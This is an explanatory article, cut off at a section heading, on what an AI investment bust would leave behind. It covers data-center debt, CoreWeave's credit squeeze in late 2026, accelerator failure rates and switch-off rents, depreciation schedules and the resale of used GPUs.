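# What happens to AI data centers and chips after an investment bust

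## What would an AI investment bust leave behind?

AI data centers house the accelerators that companies use to train and run AI models. These chips are built for the parallel arithmetic of AI and are most often Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), such as the A100, the H100 and the newer B200. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, describes the current phase of the AI boom as an infrastructure buildout as well as a software story. He estimates that the buildout could average roughly 2.8% of GDP while it lasts, more than the railroad boom at its peak, according to Columbia Business School's *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom*. Builders borrow a growing share of that money, and in the autumn of 2026 some of their lenders began to back away.

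An investment bust is a sharp and lasting drop in the money available for new AI infrastructure. Some owners would default on their debts, and some sites would be left half finished. But the chips, buildings and grid connections would still exist, and who owned them would affect how quickly AI development picked up when money returned and how many organizations could take part.

### Who borrows to build what

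The biggest owners are the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They pay for data centers largely from their other profitable businesses, but those no longer cover the full cost. The research institute Epoch AI projected in *AI data centers* that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Goldman Sachs later found that this had happened, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

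Hyperscalers also let other companies borrow on the strength of the hyperscalers' credit. They usually do this through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and owe its debt. The finance professor Karl Schmedders (2026) describes the best-known case, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80%. A vehicle called Beignet raised roughly $27 billion in debt, around 90% of the project's value. Meta's rent is expected to provide $1.12 for every $1 Beignet owes, but Meta can leave when the lease comes up for renewal every four years, subject to a guarantee on the assets' sale price.

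Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out accelerators, usually bought with borrowed money. CoreWeave, a former crypto miner, is the largest; others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. They borrow against the chips and their customers' contracts, and they may have very few customers. Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, as Schmedders notes.

Data-center developers put up the building and arrange the electricity, then lease the site to a hyperscaler or a neocloud that brings its own chips. Developers rely on the rent to repay their debt, so one with a financially weak tenant is also a weak borrower.

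OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its chip-ownership data, so repaying much of the debt depends on how much a few labs can keep paying.

### What a gigawatt consists of

The industry measures large data centers in gigawatts of power; one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) describes such a site as several assets with different lifespans, so it helps to consider each one separately when asking what a bust would leave behind.

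The $14 billion is harder to split than the total. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* includes figures from the brokerage Bernstein, which attributes about 5% of total cost to transformers and about 6% to generators and turbines. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* quotes figures from the trade publication Dgtl Infra that put land at $25–75 per square foot, compared with $600–1,100 for the whole development without computers. Applying that ratio to Epoch's $14 billion makes land 1 or 2% of the total. The shares below are rough because they combine these sources. The range for the site is wide mostly because it depends on whether on-site generators count as part of the power connection.

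| Asset class | How long it lasts | Share of cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, with their servers and networking | Years | About two-thirds | $30 billion |
| Building with cooling | Decades, with refits | About 19–25% | $8–11 billion |
| Land with a power connection | Decades or longer | About 6–13% | $3–6 billion |

Chips account for a larger share of a data center's yearly depreciation than of its up-front cost, because they have a shorter useful life. If the chips last five years and everything else lasts twenty, the chips lose $6 billion of value a year and everything else loses $0.7 billion. A buyer who wants a failed site for its chips therefore has to act sooner than one who wants its substation.

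The long-lived part may not hold its value either. Palladium adds that each new chip generation changes the value of this "durable" layer, since a hall wired and cooled for one generation may suit the next badly. A powered shell, a building with a live electricity connection but no computers, is also worth much more than one still waiting for its connection. S&P cut its rating on the secured bonds of one developer, Edged Compute, from BB+ to BB because late transmission work had pushed the opening of its Chicago site to 2028.

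### Default and idleness

People use "bust" for at least three different events: a fall in share prices, a default by an owner, and hardware going unused. These are often discussed together, but they need not happen together.

When share prices fall, the hardware stays in place. By Schmedders's count, the companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November 2026. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 70% from their May high in the same months. Its third-quarter revenue was still 168% higher than a year before. But a low share price makes it expensive to raise money by selling stock, which hurts a company that constantly needs more.

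An owner defaults when it misses a payment or breaks another term of its debt. A default can change who controls the hardware without changing what the hardware does.

Suppose a neocloud buys a cluster for $1 billion. It puts in $100 million of its own and borrows $900 million at 10%, to be repaid in five yearly installments of $237 million. Electricity, staff and the lease on the building cost $80 million a year. Customers rent every chip and pay $350 million a year, which leaves $270 million after running costs, $33 million more than the installment. After a year, rents fall by 30%. Every chip is still rented, but revenue drops to $245 million a year. That leaves $165 million after running costs, $72 million less than the installment, and the company defaults.

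Running the cluster still earns whoever controls it $165 million a year, so nobody gains by switching it off at this point. A buyer who pays $500 million and collects the lower rent for four more years makes about 12% a year. At that price, the lender loses about a third of the $753 million it is still owed, and the neocloud loses its whole stake. The cluster is a stranded asset, meaning it can no longer earn back what it cost, but it runs at full load throughout.

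An owner defaults when its yearly rent no longer covers running costs and debt payments and its reserves are gone. Low rent idles the hardware only when it falls below running costs alone. In the example, the owner can't cover its running costs and debt payments once rent drops below $317 million, but the machines are worth running until rent drops below $80 million. It therefore takes a much deeper fall in demand to create idle capacity (working hardware, or a powered site, that nobody is using) than to cause a default. Capacity can also sit idle for other reasons, such as chips arriving before the electricity, and this can happen even to an owner with no debt.

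CoreWeave's situation is a milder version of the example. CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter operating income of $207 million, net interest of $846 million and a net loss of $709 million, with $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue. Operating income, which counts the wear on the chips as a cost, didn't cover the interest. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings that leaves out depreciation, was $2.26 billion, more than twice the interest, so interest alone won't use up the company's cash next quarter. Growth is the more immediate strain. In the first nine months of 2026, Protos reports, CoreWeave spent $23.6 billion on capital projects and took in $5.6 billion of operating cash. It has to keep raising outside money to build what it has already promised its customers.

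### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Borrowing became much more expensive for CoreWeave in October. The company had sold bonds in the spring and early summer at yields just under 10%. By October 13 the yield had risen to 15%, and on November 25 the bonds due in October 2031 traded at 74.23 cents on the dollar, a yield of 17.91%, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026), a report on the German investor site Aktiencheck. CoreWeave's debt had grown from $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), to $46.9 billion at the end of September. RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) adds that the company expects to pay $1.05–1.15 billion of interest in the fourth quarter.

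Credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's failure to pay, also cost much more for some companies than for others. On November 25, five-year cover on CoreWeave cost 1,314 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $131,400 a year for each $1 million of debt. Cover on the Japanese investor SoftBank cost 501 basis points and on Oracle 356, while cover on Alphabet had cost 94 a few days earlier. Reuters and the data firm ROIC estimated from CoreWeave's price that it had a 68% chance of default.

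That number calls for caution. If insurers expect to lose a share L of the debt in a default, a yearly premium s implies a chance of default within five years of roughly 1 − e^(−5s/L). Traders usually assume that creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, so L is 0.6 and the formula gives about 66%. With a recovery of 20 cents it gives 56%, and with 70 cents 89%. The probability therefore depends on what the company's assets would sell for, and nobody knows that for a large fleet of used accelerators. The premium also includes a reward for bearing risk, and few people trade these contracts. Other estimates are far lower. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put CoreWeave's chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, and the data firm Credit Benchmark, using banks' own assessments, gives neoclouds a 4.8% chance of default within one year.

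Lenders distinguish sharply between borrowers. A Reuters analysis of December 2, which Aktiencheck relayed in *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026), compared the extra yield that 110 bonds pay over safe benchmarks:

| Borrower | Extra yield, basis points |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 18 |
| Black Pearl Compute (leases to Amazon) | 61 |
| Data-center projects as a group | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus (leases to CoreWeave) | 290 |
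| CoreWeave, unsecured | 557 |

These are three-month medians, so they lag the prices of late November. The Black Pearl and Galaxy bonds both finance data-center sites, but lenders ask nearly five times as much extra yield on the one whose tenant is CoreWeave. CoreWeave expects to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan backed by Nvidia chips, while its unsecured bonds yield about 17.5%. Lenders evidently think a claim on the hardware is worth having even if the company fails.

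Others don't want the hardware risk. Infobae, drawing on Semafor and Bloomberg, reported that the Dutch bank ING was trying to sell $500 million of data-center loans. Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares, said his firm would stay out of chip loans because he couldn't judge how such technology loses value. Carlyle let several recent deals pass, and KKR avoids remote sites, which are hard to reuse after a lease ends. Bloomberg counted at least 18 data-center financings with double-digit yields.

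AI borrowing has not collapsed. Reuters put AI-related debt issuance in 2026 at more than $500 billion by early December, with $279 billion of it from hyperscalers, over two and a half times their 2025 total. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion in roughly the week after October 29, well into the squeeze. A broader tally of AI funding, cited in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026), did fall, from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. Bank of America expects debt issuance to keep growing in 2027 and to drop by 23% in 2028. As of early December 2026, the squeeze mainly affects the price of borrowing and which companies can borrow, and the strongest companies can still do so on good terms.

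### Too little revenue, too few chips

A forecast by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, was part of what frightened investors in October. Gartner estimated on October 14 that AI data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), which carries the text of the release, gives expected revenue as no more than $3.6 trillion. Gartner warned that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could be exposed to impairment, a write-down of its value. It also predicts that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Neoclouds have to earn back what they spent on chips before the next generation replaces them, while hyperscalers have other income and could carry weak AI investments for years.

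The forecast is about returns, and it assumes that companies keep spending at the current pace, nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion over the following four years. A bust would break that assumption and reduce the revenue that owners need. Timing also explains some of the gap, because a site that opens in 2030 will have earned little by the end of the period. Gartner thinks owners might reach the 12% at the end of 2032 at the earliest. Even so, $3.6 trillion is only about half of the planned spending, before deducting electricity and interest. "Cease independent operations" covers a purchase by a larger company as well as a bankruptcy.

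None of this had produced visible idle capacity by November. Greg Clark of the technology supplier GDT warned neocloud customers that replacement capacity was very difficult to find, Patrick Kulp reported in IT Brew. CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that the company could sell all its capacity at once but was choosing to hold some back, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave also reported rising rents, even for its older chips. Both men sell computing services, so their claims deserve some skepticism.

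Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, however, said on CNBC in October that there was more computing capacity than demand. Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* explains that he was counting the large amount of computing that AI companies give away in free products, which resolves part of the contradiction. A chip that answers free questions is busy and unavailable to customers looking for capacity, but, like the cluster in the example, it doesn't bring in enough to pay for itself. If the companies behind those free products had to cut their losses, some of that work would stop, and today's scarcity could ease quickly. Full data centers in November 2026 are therefore good evidence that little hardware is idle now, but weaker evidence about what happens after a bust.

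### How much of the hardware belongs to indebted owners

The installed base is all accelerators in working order at a given time. Researchers usually count it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so the figure for December 2026 is surely much higher.

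Most AI compute belongs to companies that a credit squeeze wouldn't bring down soon. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Vulnerable companies therefore held at most the other 29%. Much of that belongs to owners that don't depend on debt in a way that would expose them to a squeeze, including Chinese companies, businesses that buy chips for their own use, national laboratories, and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Epoch thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group after the hyperscalers, but it has no full breakdown, according to its *Methodology*.

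CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of active capacity at the end of 2025, gives a minimum for the share of AI computing held by debt-dependent owners. Epoch's power figures count only the chips, and it estimates that a whole data center draws about twice as much. That puts the world total near 20 gigawatts and CoreWeave's share at about 4%, or up to 8% if its 850 megawatts leave out most of the overhead. Dozens of smaller neoclouds add to that. A reasonable guess is that debt-dependent owners hold 10 to 20% of the installed base, which would have been 1.5 to 3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, but this could be off by half in either direction.

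Two of Epoch's definitions push it upward. Epoch counts Oracle as a hyperscaler, though lenders price Oracle's debt more like a data-center project's than like Microsoft's. Epoch also assigns chips to whoever controls them, regardless of who legally owns them, so hardware partly owned by a vehicle like the one behind Hyperion is counted as the tenant's.

These owners would also leave behind sites that have no chips yet. CoreWeave ended September with more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power and over 4.6 gigawatts under contract. Equipping the remaining 2.9 gigawatts would take about $87 billion of computing hardware at Epoch's average cost. If lenders refused to finance it, most of the company's contracted power would be tied to leases, building sites and grid connections without chips.

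## How long does a used accelerator stay worth running?

An accelerator's working life ends when it breaks or when running it costs more than it earns. Its accounting life, the period over which the owner spreads its cost in the books, can end years earlier or later, but only affects when the owner reports losses. After a bust, breakage limits how many working machines a buyer can count on, and whether those machines stay switched on depends on their earnings.

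### How often the chips break

Large clusters fail often, mostly because they contain so many parts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that at best ran for 56.6 hours between failures. That is one failure per 170,000 chip-hours, so each chip would fail about once in 19 years, or about 5% a year. The paper also describes Meta's training of OPT-175B, an early large language model, on 992 A100s, which needed more than 105 restarts, about one every 14 hours. Per chip, restarts were twelve times as frequent as failures in the 3,000-GPU cluster, probably because software and network faults can also stop a training run.

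Both numbers include many faults that technicians can clear with a restart or a small repair, so neither is a count of dead chips. If every failure in the 3,000-GPU cluster had destroyed a chip, and the failure rate stayed constant, about 73% of the chips would still work after six years. The real share is probably higher, unless old chips fail much more often than young ones. That remains possible because no H100 has yet run for six years.

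*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 chips. It finds that the chips' memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of their hardware. It also estimates that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures. At that rate, a buyer who needs 10,000 working chips for one job would need 10,500 to 12,000 in total.

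Spares matter much more for training than for answering users' questions (inference). A training run spread over thousands of chips usually stops when one of them fails, so larger runs are interrupted more often. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) tested projections of this effect on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s. At the failure rate of the 3,000-GPU cluster, a job using all 24,000 chips would stop about every seven hours. If the same chips served a chatbot, each failure would take out only one server. An aging cluster can therefore remain good for inference after it has become poorly suited to training.

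### The rent at which machines go dark

Breakage leaves most of the chips usable for years, so what they earn usually decides when they stop. An owner should keep a chip running as long as

rental price × utilization > electricity + hosting + upkeep,

with everything except utilization measured in dollars per hour. Utilization is the share of hours for which customers pay. As with the neocloud's $1 billion cluster, what the owner paid or still owes doesn't count, and neither does any other cost that would continue with the machine off.

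An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. As a rough check, the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis has 300 megawatts of capacity and more than 220,000 GPUs of several types, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. That is just under 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one H100 costs about $0.11 an hour.

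An H100 rents for far more than its electricity costs. Waters (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the Ornn Compute Price Index, which tracks completed trades, put the rental price at $3.19 an hour. If customers rent the chip all the time, that price could fall by 96% and still cover the electricity.

Electricity is only one of the running costs. Suppose that space in someone else's data center costs $150 per kilowatt per month, or $0.29 an hour for an H100, and that staff, repairs and network access add another $0.10 an hour. Both figures vary a lot between sites. The table shows the rent below which the owner should switch the machine off, with the fall from $3.19 to that rent in brackets.

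| Costs that end at switch-off | Always rented | Rented 70% of the time | Rented half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only ($0.11) | $0.11 (96%) | $0.16 (95%) | $0.22 (93%) |
| Electricity and upkeep ($0.21) | $0.21 (93%) | $0.30 (91%) | $0.42 (87%) |
| Electricity, upkeep and hosting ($0.50) | $0.50 (84%) | $0.71 (78%) | $1.00 (69%) |

Which row applies depends on the owner. A company that owns its building, or can't get out of its lease, has to pay for the space anyway, so it should keep running its accelerators even when they rent for very little. A tenant whose lease is about to end will shut them down much sooner.

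Older chips stop being worth running after a smaller fall in rent. An A100 rented for $1.04 an hour in late November, according to the same index. If it uses 0.8 kilowatts in all, it costs $0.33 an hour to run under the assumptions above. At 70% utilization, the owner must charge $0.47 an hour to cover that cost, so a 55% fall in rent would be enough to justify shutting it down. For an H100 in the same hall, rent would have to fall 78%.

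Prices and utilization are likely to fall together in a bust. Providers often set an on-demand price and rarely change it, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains, so weak demand first shows up as unrented machines. Suppose the H100's rent fell by 58%, to $1.34 an hour, and customers rented it only 40% of the time. It would bring in an average of $0.54 an hour, barely more than the $0.50 it costs to run in rented space. A severe bust could therefore lead owners to turn off many H100s in expensive locations, but only if prices and utilization both fell.

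### When a new chip could use the same power

Where electricity connections are scarce, replacing an old chip can make sense even if it still covers its costs. The owner has a fixed number of kilowatts and should use them for whatever earns the most after paying for any new hardware.

Suppose a B200 uses 2 kilowatts in all and costs $68,000, roughly the asking price per chip of a server with B300s, a newer version. Over five years, that price works out to $1.55 an hour. An H100 rented at $3.19 an hour earns $2.28 per kilowatt-hour. To earn as much per kilowatt-hour and also cover its purchase price, the B200 must rent for 2 × $2.28 + $1.55, or about $6.11 an hour. With 10% interest on the purchase, it must rent for about $6.60. Electricity and hosting don't affect the comparison if they cost the same per kilowatt for both chips.

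Advertised B200 prices fall on both sides of that line. Waters gives a market median of $8.19 and a cheapest offer of $4.11. An owner who can charge the median should replace the H100s, but one who would have to match the cheapest offer should keep them. The case for replacement is weaker than the median suggests, because the H100 figure comes from actual trades and the B200 prices are only advertised.

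A general fall in rents would also make replacement less attractive. If both chips' rents fell by the same percentage, the B200 would earn less extra rent over the H100, but its purchase price would not fall automatically. In this example, even ignoring interest, replacing the H100 would no longer be profitable once rents had fallen by about 57%, unless new chips also became cheaper. A bust would also leave some powered halls without tenants and make it hard to borrow for new hardware. More old chips would then stay where they are, or move to a site with spare power, provided their rent still covered their running costs.

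Better chips can also make old ones uneconomical without replacing them, by lowering the market price of their output. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes that an H100 becomes uneconomical when its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. Nvidia claims that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, cuts the cost of each token (a word or piece of a word) by up to 90% compared with Hopper, the H100's generation. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* describes the 90% figure as something of a best case, because the customer that achieved it had also rebuilt its whole system and moved away from closed models. The game developer Latitude reported a 75% cut, partly from using a less precise number format.

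If every customer could get Latitude's saving, an H100 would have to rent for about $0.80 to match Blackwell's price per token, just above the $0.71 switch-off point. With a 90% saving, the matching rent would be $0.32, and the H100 would be worth running only for someone who didn't have to pay for hosting. Nvidia has an obvious interest in these numbers, but they suggest that a plentiful supply of Blackwell chips could make H100s too expensive to run, which a fall in demand might not do.

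### What rents have done since 2023

Rents for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, fell for two years and then recovered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell, the next generation, shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away," but so far Blackwell hasn't been plentiful enough for that to happen.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes rental prices going back to 2023. The research firm's composite combines advertised and surveyed prices and gives extra weight to the largest clouds. Its one-year contract prices, shown as the range covering the middle half of the prices it collected, are closer to what most customers pay, because most rental volume is on contracts of six months or longer.

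| Period | H100 composite, per hour | H100 one-year contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Critics of chip lending often cite the composite's 57% fall between late 2023 and October 2025. The midpoint of the one-year range fell by 43%, then rose from $1.70 to $2.35 by March 2026, while the composite hardly moved. SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery to AI agents, image and video generation, and wider use of open models. Expensive memory chips also pushed up server prices, so some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. By March, customers were renewing some H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

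Rents kept climbing for most of 2026. By late October, H100s cost 35% more to rent than in January and B200s 120% more, according to figures from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even A100 rents had risen. But the German article *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026) reports that the B200's spot price fell from $6.11 to $4.22 over three weeks in May and June.

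Estimates of H100 rents in late 2026 vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, against $2.74 on an index of neocloud transactions. Ornn's H100 price was $3.19 in late November, down 4.2% from a month earlier, and its A100 price was down 3.7%. Microsoft advertised H100s at $12.29 on demand and about $2.27 as spot capacity, which a provider can usually take back at short notice. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has reported commodity prices for over a century, began assessing GPU rents only in late 2026.

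On November 25, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its quotes for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a cut of up to 35%. SpaceX was also offering a cluster of 50,000 H200s for about $5 an hour each from early 2027, because Anthropic might not renew its lease. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news item, says that price was about 23% below that week's H200 trades.

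The cuts may not reflect the wider market. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research thinks SpaceX merely brought small customers close to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid. ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports a different explanation from SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, who said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large ones built for training. SpaceX rents out the large ones, so his claim needs independent support. Even the reduced Blackwell quotes are well above the cheapest B200 offers elsewhere. The small declines in Ornn's indexes are better evidence that the market had softened by late November, though June's drop was much larger and didn't last.

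### Do the owners' accounts assume too long a life?

Most large owners spread the cost of a server evenly over its assumed life, a method called straight-line depreciation. A $40,000 chip reduces its owner's reported profit by $6,667 a year on a six-year schedule and by $13,333 a year on a three-year one. *Depreciation* (dshr, 2025), by a blogger who was at Nvidia in its early days, quotes The Economist on the periods that big owners use. The table shows these periods along with figures for two neoclouds from *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026).

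| Owner | Assumed server life |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Six years, up from four in 2022 |
| Alphabet | Six years, up from four in 2023 |
| Oracle | Six years, up from five in 2024 |
| Amazon | Six years from 2024, then back to five for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | Five and a half years, up from five in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years |
| Nebius | Five years, up from four in 2026 |

The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before 2008, thinks such periods are far too long. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The Economist calculated that, if share prices kept the same ratio to profits, a three-year life would take $780 billion off the combined value of five large owners, and a two-year life would take off $1.6 trillion. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* describes investors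 who consider even five years borderline feasible at best.

Defenders of long chip lifetimes expect chips to move to easier work as they age. SiliconANGLE (2025) predicts that they will run inference in their third and fourth years, then jobs such as fine-tuning and internal data processing into a fifth year or later. An executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* says his neocloud still runs GPUs that its accountants have written down to zero. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every model it tracked were 9–143% higher than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. But neoclouds and AI investors both benefit from longer chip lifetimes, and rents during a shortage are a poor guide to rents in a chip's sixth year.

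H100 rents allow a rough test of Burry's warning. Suppose someone had bought an H100 in the second half of 2023 and rented it out on three one-year contracts at the middle of SemiAnalysis's range, about $2.98, $2.15 and $1.75 an hour. After running costs of $0.50 an hour, the owner would have collected about $47,000 by the second half of 2026. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of its hardware price index lists an asking price of $40,555 per GPU for a new H100 server. If the buyer had paid that much in 2023, the chip would have returned about 9% a year by the end of its third year and would still be earning money. Burry's warning therefore looks too pessimistic for the earliest H100s.

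Later buyers had a worse deal. At October 2025's rent of $1.70 an hour, the same chip would have made $10,500 a year after running costs and taken almost four years to earn back its price, even without interest. Those buyers needed the chip to last a long time or rents to recover, as they later did. A six-year depreciation schedule leaves half the price on the books after three years, when one bad year for rents could wipe out much of what remains. Such a schedule doesn't necessarily mean that the owner is hiding losses.

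### Selling a used accelerator

Used accelerators are mostly sold through brokers who don't publish their prices. Cloud companies commonly pass retired servers to specialist firms that wipe or destroy the drives, then refurbish, resell or recycle the rest. Few H100s reached those firms in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that AI labs were renewing contracts for their H100 and H200 clusters, and that some H100 contracts now ran through 2028.

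Hashrate Index, which collects vendors' advertised prices, found refurbished servers with eight H100s at a median of $246,000, or $30,750 per GPU, 24% less than new ones. The most expensive offer was 1.73 times the cheapest, so there isn't really one market price. These are asking prices, and buyers may pay less. Hashrate Index's parent company, Luxor, also sells AI hardware.

The small discount contradicts one of dshr's predictions. In October 2025 he argued that if a borrower defaulted a year after buying chips, the lender would still value them on its books at 80% of the purchase price, but a buyer would offer more like 20% because a better generation would be on its way. Sellers of refurbished H100s instead asked 76% of the new price. But they were selling during a shortage, and dshr was describing a forced sale. A bust could cause many forced sales at once, so his 20% figure may still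 be a fair warning for anyone lending against chips.

Several features of the hardware narrow the group of possible buyers:

- Most data-center GPUs come as SXM modules, which fit only on a special server board and not in an ordinary computer. Large buyers prefer them all the same. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, mentions a customer who wanted H200s in this form and refused the plug-in PCIe version.
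- Newer systems come as whole racks. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack costing up to $6.5 million, and many older halls can't supply enough power or cooling for it.
- Training needs fast links between servers. In SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*, a company looking for 128 H200s asked for eight high-speed network cards in every server, plus round-the-clock maintenance.
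- Buyers pay more for a warranty. The same report lists a Chinese server with a three-year warranty at 3.25 million yuan, against 2.4 million for a more basic model. The dearer server also has more memory, which explains part of the gap.

These obstacles are smaller if the cluster stays where it is and only the owner or tenant changes. For example, SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic because the site's mix of GPU types made it awkward for training. Anthropic wanted it mainly to serve Claude users.

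In October 2026 the reseller Core 4 Solutions listed a cluster on eBay that would have to be moved. It asked $59.7 million for 300 racks with 9,600 A100s and 4,200 processors, or about $6,200 per GPU including the surrounding equipment. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* estimates that the GPUs alone were worth about $24 million, and the GPUs, processors and memory together about $28 million, roughly half the asking price. The listing later ended, but Mint found no confirmation of a sale, so $59.7 million is only what the seller hoped to get.

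An A100 at November's rent and 70% utilization would earn about $3,500 a year after the running costs assumed earlier. The buyer of the eBay cluster would then recover the purchase price in a little under two years, not counting the cost of the move. A refurbished H100 at $30,750 would take almost exactly two years. The A100 is the riskier purchase if rents fall. At half the rent, it would take about twenty years to pay for itself, because running costs would use up nearly all of its income, while the H100 would take almost six. Old chips could become very cheap in a bust, but many would still be a bad purchase for anyone without cheap power and space.

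### When miners sold their graphics cards

Cryptocurrency miners have already faced the same decision. They earn coins by running calculations around the clock, and they should switch off a machine when the coins it earns are worth less than the electricity it uses. Estimates of a machine's useful life vary widely depending on how its end is defined. According to dshr, the analyst Paul Butler found that recent bitcoin-mining machines kept producing coins for about four years. The researchers Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll instead compared the coins' value with the cost of electricity, and put the useful life at 15 months. Miners often assumed five years in their accounts.

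Bitcoin mining machines have no other use, but miners of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, used the same graphics cards as people who play computer games. Ethereum's price fell by more than 90% during 2018, and many miners sold their cards. In September 2022 Ethereum ended mining, and its miners had to mine much less profitable coins or sell their cards. Secondhand card prices fell steeply both times, and in 2018 Nvidia also had unsold gaming cards.

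Owners of AI chips are unlikely to lose their main income overnight, as Ethereum miners did in 2022, because the chips do many kinds of work for many customers. But their hardware may be harder to resell. Miners could sell single cards to anyone with a desktop computer, and millions of gamers had been waiting for cheaper ones. A server with eight H100s needs a buyer with a suitable room, a strong power supply and enough work to fill it, and there may be far fewer such buyers if AI companies cut back at the same time.

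## Who takes control when the owner cannot pay?

Lenders have trouble repossessing servers that are hard to move. After a default, control of a cluster usually depends on the loan documents and a bankruptcy court, though sometimes a contract signed years earlier already specifies who takes over.

The neocloud with the $1 billion cluster illustrates how this works under US law. Suppose it has put the chips in a special-purpose vehicle that also owes the loan, so the lenders don't have to compete for the chips with the parent company's other creditors. Such vehicles had issued $79 billion of data-center debt in 2026 by the autumn, mostly as joint ventures between cloud providers and financial institutions, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026). The neocloud rents its hall from a colocation company, a landlord that leases out space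 with power and cooling. Neoclouds are a growing class of tenant for these landlords, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*.

As before, the borrower still owes $753 million after a year, and the fall in rents has left it $72 million short of the next installment. One customer has just signed a four-year contract for the whole cluster at the lower rent.

### From the missed payment to the court

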